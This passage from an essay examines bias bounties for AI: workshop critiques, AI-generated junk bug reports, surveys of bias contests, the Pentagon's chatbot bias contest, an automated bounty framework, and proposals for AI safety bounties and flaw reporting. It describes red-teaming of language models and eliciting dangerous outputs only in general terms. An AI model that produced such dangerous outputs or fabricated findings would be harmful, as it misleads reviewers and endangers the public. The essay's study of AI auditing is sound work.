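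The organizers had hoped for better scoring rubrics, but the participants questioned the whole exercise. One team asked whether a bounty serves the interests of the majority or of specific groups, which resembles Costanza-Chock's objection to Twitter's multiplier for the number of users affected. Another team noted that filters trained on data from a whole user base can miss slurs that only small hate groups use.

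Gender inference is one example of why it matters who runs a bounty program. One team argued that companies should let users report their own gender instead of inferring it. A company that runs its own bounty could treat each wrong guess as a flaw and pay for evidence that helps it guess better, while the people affected might want it to stop guessing. Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be an effective form of auditing unless communities own them, and that communities should decide which systems are suitable for a bounty. Even then, they want bounties combined with joint design, redress and ways to refuse a system.

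This conclusion goes further than the workshop's records support. Seven of the nine teams discussed how algorithms misrepresent queer people, and six discussed the risks of taking part. Only two discussed ownership, incentives and responsibilities, while three doubted that bounties work and three raised accessibility problems. Dennler and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants were conference-goers with the technical knowledge to scrutinize AI systems. The demand for ownership is therefore better read as the organizers' argument than as a measured preference of queer communities.

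Community ownership would solve the problem in Rubinovitz's proposal, where the company under scrutiny defines bias, but it would not give the community the model, the data or the power to withdraw a harmful system. A community group would also need money for prizes and staff. If the company refused to cooperate, the group's researchers would need the legal protection that the League wants for adversarial research.

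### The flood of AI-generated reports

Whoever owns a bounty has to review the submissions, and this became much harder in 2026. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty program for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google had warned of the surge in March, complaining of trivial issues and bugs that AI had made up (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Several other large technology companies have described similar surges to the press or the public (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

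AI greatly reduces the work of writing a report but doesn't reduce the work of checking it as much. At HackerOne's estimated rate of 50 to 70 percent invalid reports, reviewers read two or three reports for each valid one. If AI tripled the total without adding any valid reports, they would have to read six to ten.

The obvious way to keep out junk reports is to restrict who can submit. Trail of Bits notes that *Fixing a Hole* had already recommended invitation-only programs to avoid trivial and duplicate reports. But invitations tend to go to hunters with a record of valid findings, which newcomers don't have, and most people in private programs sign non-disclosure agreements. A company that closes its program to keep out junk could therefore unintentionally end up with the narrow participation and secrecy that Kenway and colleagues wanted to avoid.

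Bias bounties look especially vulnerable to AI-generated reports, because an AI system can produce a plausible complaint of unfairness in seconds and reviewers often have no exploit to run to test it. But the same tools could help a community advocate who can't program to write the kind of code that Twitter required. Organizers could keep entry open, require evidence that others can reproduce, and help people without technical training to produce it. That would take more staff time per report than most security bounties require now.

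## Do algorithmic harms suit the bounty model, and what have later programs shown?

Bounties work in security because people agree that a bug is a flaw, someone else can reproduce it, engineers can patch it, and the owner wants it gone. Algorithmic harms often meet none of these conditions.

### How a harm differs from a bug

Security researchers share a working definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that many important reports of bias don't fit this definition. Their example is Facebook's moderation models, which enforce a complicated rulebook for billions of people. An outsider can write a damning report that reveals no real fault in the system. Facebook can also dismiss a valid report by claiming that the errors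 are within the normal range, which outsiders can't check.

Algorithmic harms are also harder to reproduce than security bugs. One working exploit proves a security bug, but to show bias, a finder has to demonstrate a pattern across a fair sample of cases, because any model is expected to make some mistakes. Companies update the models they host without making the version clear to users, so the pattern may disappear before anyone else can confirm it.

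Repairing an algorithmic harm may require developers to retrain a model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. In ZDNet's *The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms*, Raji raises the possibility that a finding of bias could force a company to redesign its whole engineering process or withdraw the product. Bogdan Kulynych, who won Twitter's contest, pointed out that sometimes there is nothing to patch, because the harm comes from the design. TNW's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* gives the example of an algorithm that spreads clickbait to maximize engagement, where the company has no "bug" that it wants to fix.

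Raji considered the owner's incentive weak. When Raji audited Amazon's facial recognition software and found gender and racial bias, the company was "incredibly hostile and defensive". Payouts also suggest that the incentive is weak. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional security finding (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026), about seven times the largest known prize pool for an entire bias contest.

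How much these differences matter depends on the system. Twitter's cropping model suited a bounty fairly well, since few people defended its biases, anyone could rerun the code, and the company could do without automatic cropping. A welfare-fraud model like Rotterdam's would be much harder to handle in all three respects.

### What an organization needs first

Kenway and colleagues' answer to these problems is "digestive systems" that let an organization sort reports of harm and act on them. They warn that the appeal of bounties can hide how much else security teams do. Those teams follow a "secure development lifecycle", looking for weaknesses from the design stage onward, and bounties supplement that work.

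Kenway and colleagues want a similar lifecycle for algorithmic harms. A city buying a fraud model, for example, might consider who could be hurt before buying it, compare error rates across groups before using it, and give someone the authority to switch it off. This would help with disputed findings and difficult repairs, but less with the incentive problem, because an organization that doesn't want to hear about harms has little reason to build the capacity to handle them.

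*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a later bounty that had a way to handle reports with no quick fix. In August 2024, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from OLMo's safety program decided whether to change the model's documentation, and paid hackers who showed that the public needed clearer information about its purpose, abilities or hazards. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2020. Better documentation helps a city choose a model, but does little for someone the model has already misjudged.

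### The programs after Twitter's

In November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues searched for every program that had paid outsiders to identify and report bias in AI. One researcher went through all 216 results from Google and the first 100 from Google Scholar. Two other academic databases returned nothing. The search covered only English-language material, so it could have missed programs elsewhere, but it turned up just five:

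| Organizer | Year | Prizes | What entrants could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | $7,000 | The model and its code |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | $16,000 | 15,000 computer-generated faces |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | $24,000 | A language model, through a chat window |
| Bugcrowd | 2024 | Varies with the severity of the bias | Depends on the client |
| Humane Intelligence | From 2024 | $9,900 to $10,000 per challenge | Datasets |

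Even this short list includes programs that were mostly data science competitions with a fairness theme. Bias Buccaneers asked entrants to build a model that labeled faces by skin tone, age group and perceived gender. Participants in the Queer in AI workshop wanted companies to stop this kind of gender inference. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Rumman Chowdhury, asked entrants in one challenge to build a detector for extremist images, and in another to recommend places to plant trees. We can learn little from these competitions about whether outsiders can find harms in a working system and get the owner to act.

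Bugcrowd's service is closer to an ordinary bounty, but it is private. Bugcrowd pays the hacker only after the customer approves the finding, so a customer can decide that its own product isn't biased and owe nothing.

Most of the winners Kucenko and colleagues could identify came from quantitative fields such as AI, engineering and data science, though some came from other fields, including ecology and technology policy. The technical nature of the tasks probably explains this, rather than formal entry rules, since four of the five programs were open to the public. But the survey covered only winners, so it doesn't show who entered and lost or who never tried.

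The market research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022, and Kenway and colleagues also expected the trend to accelerate. It didn't, even though the UK government and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both recommended bias bounties. Kucenko and colleagues discuss several possible reasons: companies may fear that a bounty will look like an admission of bias, bring bad publicity or uncover a problem that requires starting again with new data.

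### The Pentagon's contest

The Department of Defense offered the most money, and one entrant left a detailed account of the judging. Bugcrowd and the software firm ConductorAI ran the contest, which opened on January 29, 2024. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the rules defined bias in legal terms, as output with a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects. Entrants didn't need to write code, because they gave an open-source language model realistic but fictional military tasks and reported biased answers through a button in the chat window.

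Keith Hoodlet, a security professional who won first prize, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* on the blog securingdev. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings advanced to a final round, and the top three won $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000. The remaining prize money comes to $250 for each of the other 32 finalists, or $50 for each finding they needed to qualify.

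Hoodlet submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women and often assumed that senior officers were men. When Hoodlet asked it to choose between companies' proposals and gave it details about their chief executives, it regularly picked companies led by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names.

The organizers had no taxonomy for scoring findings and no clear guidelines for deciding whether an answer was biased. Reviewers rejected some answers because the model had hedged, for example by calling women "likely" to be caretakers at home. They reproduced other findings but rejected them because the client saw no bias, and gave no further explanation. About a dozen more lost their valid status after Hoodlet asked reviewers to correct their priority. This is one competitor's account, but Hoodlet won the contest and so had less reason than most to exaggerate the problems with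 the judging.

Hoodlet began recording repeated trials to persuade the reviewers. In one test, the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. Hoodlet put the odds of this happening by chance at less than 0.06 percent. They are far lower, at one in a billion, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five and the model repeated its first choice nine times. But consistency doesn't prove bias, since a model that always picked the three best candidates would be just as consistent. A better test is to change only the protected trait and see whether the choice changes. Hoodlet moved toward this method during the contest, holding most factors constant and varying the one under test.

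The department had promised a second bias bounty, but Kucenko and colleagues found no trace of one. It later ran a different kind of exercise with Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the military tested three language models on summarizing medical notes and giving medical advice, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare* (2025). They produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. In its announcement, in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, the department contrasts this with the earlier exercise "utilizing a financial bounty".

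So people who knew the work well were willing to look for problems, apparently without prizes. The department didn't name the models or the specific biases, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 800 findings mattered or whether anyone fixed them.

### Bias bounties since the survey

Humane Intelligence appears to be the only organization still running public bias bounties. In October and November 2025 it held one on how well videoconferencing tools serve neurodivergent people, with both a machine learning track and a design track, which opened the contest to a wider range of skills. Still, the community seems fairly small. Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty* lists six names among the winners in more than one of the first four sets of challenges.

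The nonprofit then moved its program to Zindi, a data science platform, to cut costs and reach more people. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge*, scheduled for August 28 to October 31, 2026, asked entrants to measure gaps in open map data across the United States. The organizers suspected that the communities most exposed to wildfire, heat and drought were among the worst mapped, which could delay emergency services.

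A new automated tool gave each entry a bias scorecard, which showed, for example, how the gaps differed between tribal and non-tribal areas. But the ranking depended on accuracy alone. Of the advertised $10,000, only $500 was for the best discovery of bias.

### A bounty that a computer can judge

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a much more automated scheme than a scorecard, in which a computer checks each submission, sets the payment and repairs the model.

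A hunter submits a rule that picks out a group of people, along with a model that makes better predictions for that group than the owner's model does. The hunter has to supply a better model because some groups are hard for any model to predict. For example, no face recognition system does well on photos where something covers the face.

The computer then tests the submission on holdout data, labeled cases it keeps back for checking. It measures the group's share of all cases, *μ*, and the drop in the error rate within the group, *Δ*. Their product, *μΔ*, is the drop in the overall error rate. If *μΔ* is large enough, the owner pays in proportion to it and updates the model, using *h* for people in the group and *f* for everyone else. A refined version of the update keeps later changes from raising the error much for groups that earlier hunters helped.

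For example, suppose a city's fraud model gets 100 out of 1,000 holdout cases wrong. A hunter finds that 100 of the 1,000 cases involve young single mothers and that the model gets 30 of those wrong. The hunter's new model gets only 18 wrong. The group's share of cases, *μ*, is 0.1, and the drop in its error rate, *Δ*, is 0.12. The overall error rate therefore falls by *μΔ*, or 0.012, from 10 percent to 8.8 percent. If the city pays $1,000 for each tenth of a percentage point, the hunter earns $12,000. The city's total bill can't exceed $100,000, because the error rate can't fall below zero.

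This approach solves all four problems for one narrow kind of harm. An error count shows whether there is a flaw, testing on the holdout data reproduces it, the hunter supplies the patch, and the owner gets a more accurate model. The approach would also handle large numbers of AI-generated submissions better than human reviewers would.

But the scheme favors large groups even more strongly than Twitter's rubric did. Suppose another hunter finds a group of 10 people in the same data and cuts the errors from six to two. The group's error rate falls by 40 percentage points instead of 12, but *μΔ* is only 0.004, so the payment would be a third of the first hunter's. The scheme also needs a minimum improvement so that it doesn't pay for chance results, and if the city set that minimum at 0.0075, the second hunter would get nothing.

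The check's mathematical guarantee also requires a huge amount of data. The formula is *n* ≥ 65 ln(2*U*/*δ*)/*ε*³, where *n* is the number of holdout cases, *U* the number of submissions, *δ* the chance that the check fails and *ε* the smallest improvement it must accept. A minimum of 0.0075 corresponds to an *ε* of 0.01. For 1,000 submissions and a 5 percent chance of failure, the city would need about 690 million cases. It could run the same check with far fewer cases, but without the guarantee.

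Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can't correct for collecting the wrong data. If a city's sample represents a group poorly, a model can score well on the holdout data and still work poorly for that group in practice. Biased labels cause a similar problem. If officials had investigated young mothers more often, a hunter could earn money by predicting those skewed records more accurately. The scheme also can't reward someone for showing that the city shouldn't score people at all.

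A small trial of the scheme involved 83 students in 36 teams. Kucenko and colleagues report that approaches combining human analysis with automated search worked better than purely automated ones. That is some reason to keep people in the search, even if a computer does the judging.

### What others took from the League

Kucenko and colleagues used the League's design levers to compare programs, so the League clearly influenced their survey, but the contests have other origins. Former Twitter staff founded Bias Buccaneers, and Chowdhury brought the idea to Humane Intelligence. Globus-Harris and colleagues trace the idea to Elazari Bar On's 2018 article and mention Twitter's contest as an early version.

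The League's report also influenced work on a different kind of bounty. Patrick Levermore wanted to reward people who get AI models to do dangerous things, such as explain how to make a virus. His *AI Safety Bounties*, written for Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023, names the League's report as one of its main sources and compares programs under many of the same headings, including disclosure, participation and access.

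Levermore preferred to have an independent body define dangerous capabilities and pay up to $1 million to anyone who demonstrated one in a publicly available model. Alternatively, an AI company could offer prizes of up to $10,000 for public entries judged by a panel, or pay trusted hunters up to $100,000 to test private systems. Levermore expected these bounties to work less well than security bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix quickly.

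The closest precedent, OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, was discouraging. It drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher felt that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from the entries, and mostly blamed how the company had set up the contest. Levermore thought a company could still use large numbers of reports to learn which known problems were most common.

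AI companies' main bounty programs still concentrate on security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the bounty channels of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered vulnerabilities. Google's channel accepted three of the four types of prompt attack that the company defines and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI's separate form for safety incidents was the only one of the four company channels that provided for neither public disclosure nor sharing reports with other organizations.

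### Reporting flaws without a bounty

Other proposals borrow security's reporting procedures but don't depend on rewards. They resemble the League's recommendations, perhaps only because both draw on coordinated disclosure in security.

Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's purpose and limits. Any unexpected behavior outside those bounds would count as a flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. This system would have given the Pentagon's entrants a written standard and a way to appeal. But because the developer writes the standard, a system that causes harm while working as its developer intended might have no "flaw" to report.

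Longpre and colleagues address the more practical problem that people often don't know where to send a report. Many of the AI flaw researchers they spoke to hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and the forms they studied had from 7 to 53 fields. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets someone fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases. It accepts reports of harm that has already happened and of flaws that might cause harm. Unlike CRASH, it isn't meant to reach the lawyers and community organizers who could help someone who has lost benefits.

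Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats security vulnerabilities and harmful behavior differently. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, a problem counts as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could exploit it, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days.

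It classes most other problems, including manipulation and hate speech, as behavioral flaws, and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. The decision depends on whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just stop people from choosing a safer product. If nobody can fix a harmful behavior soon, keeping it secret may only expose more people to it.
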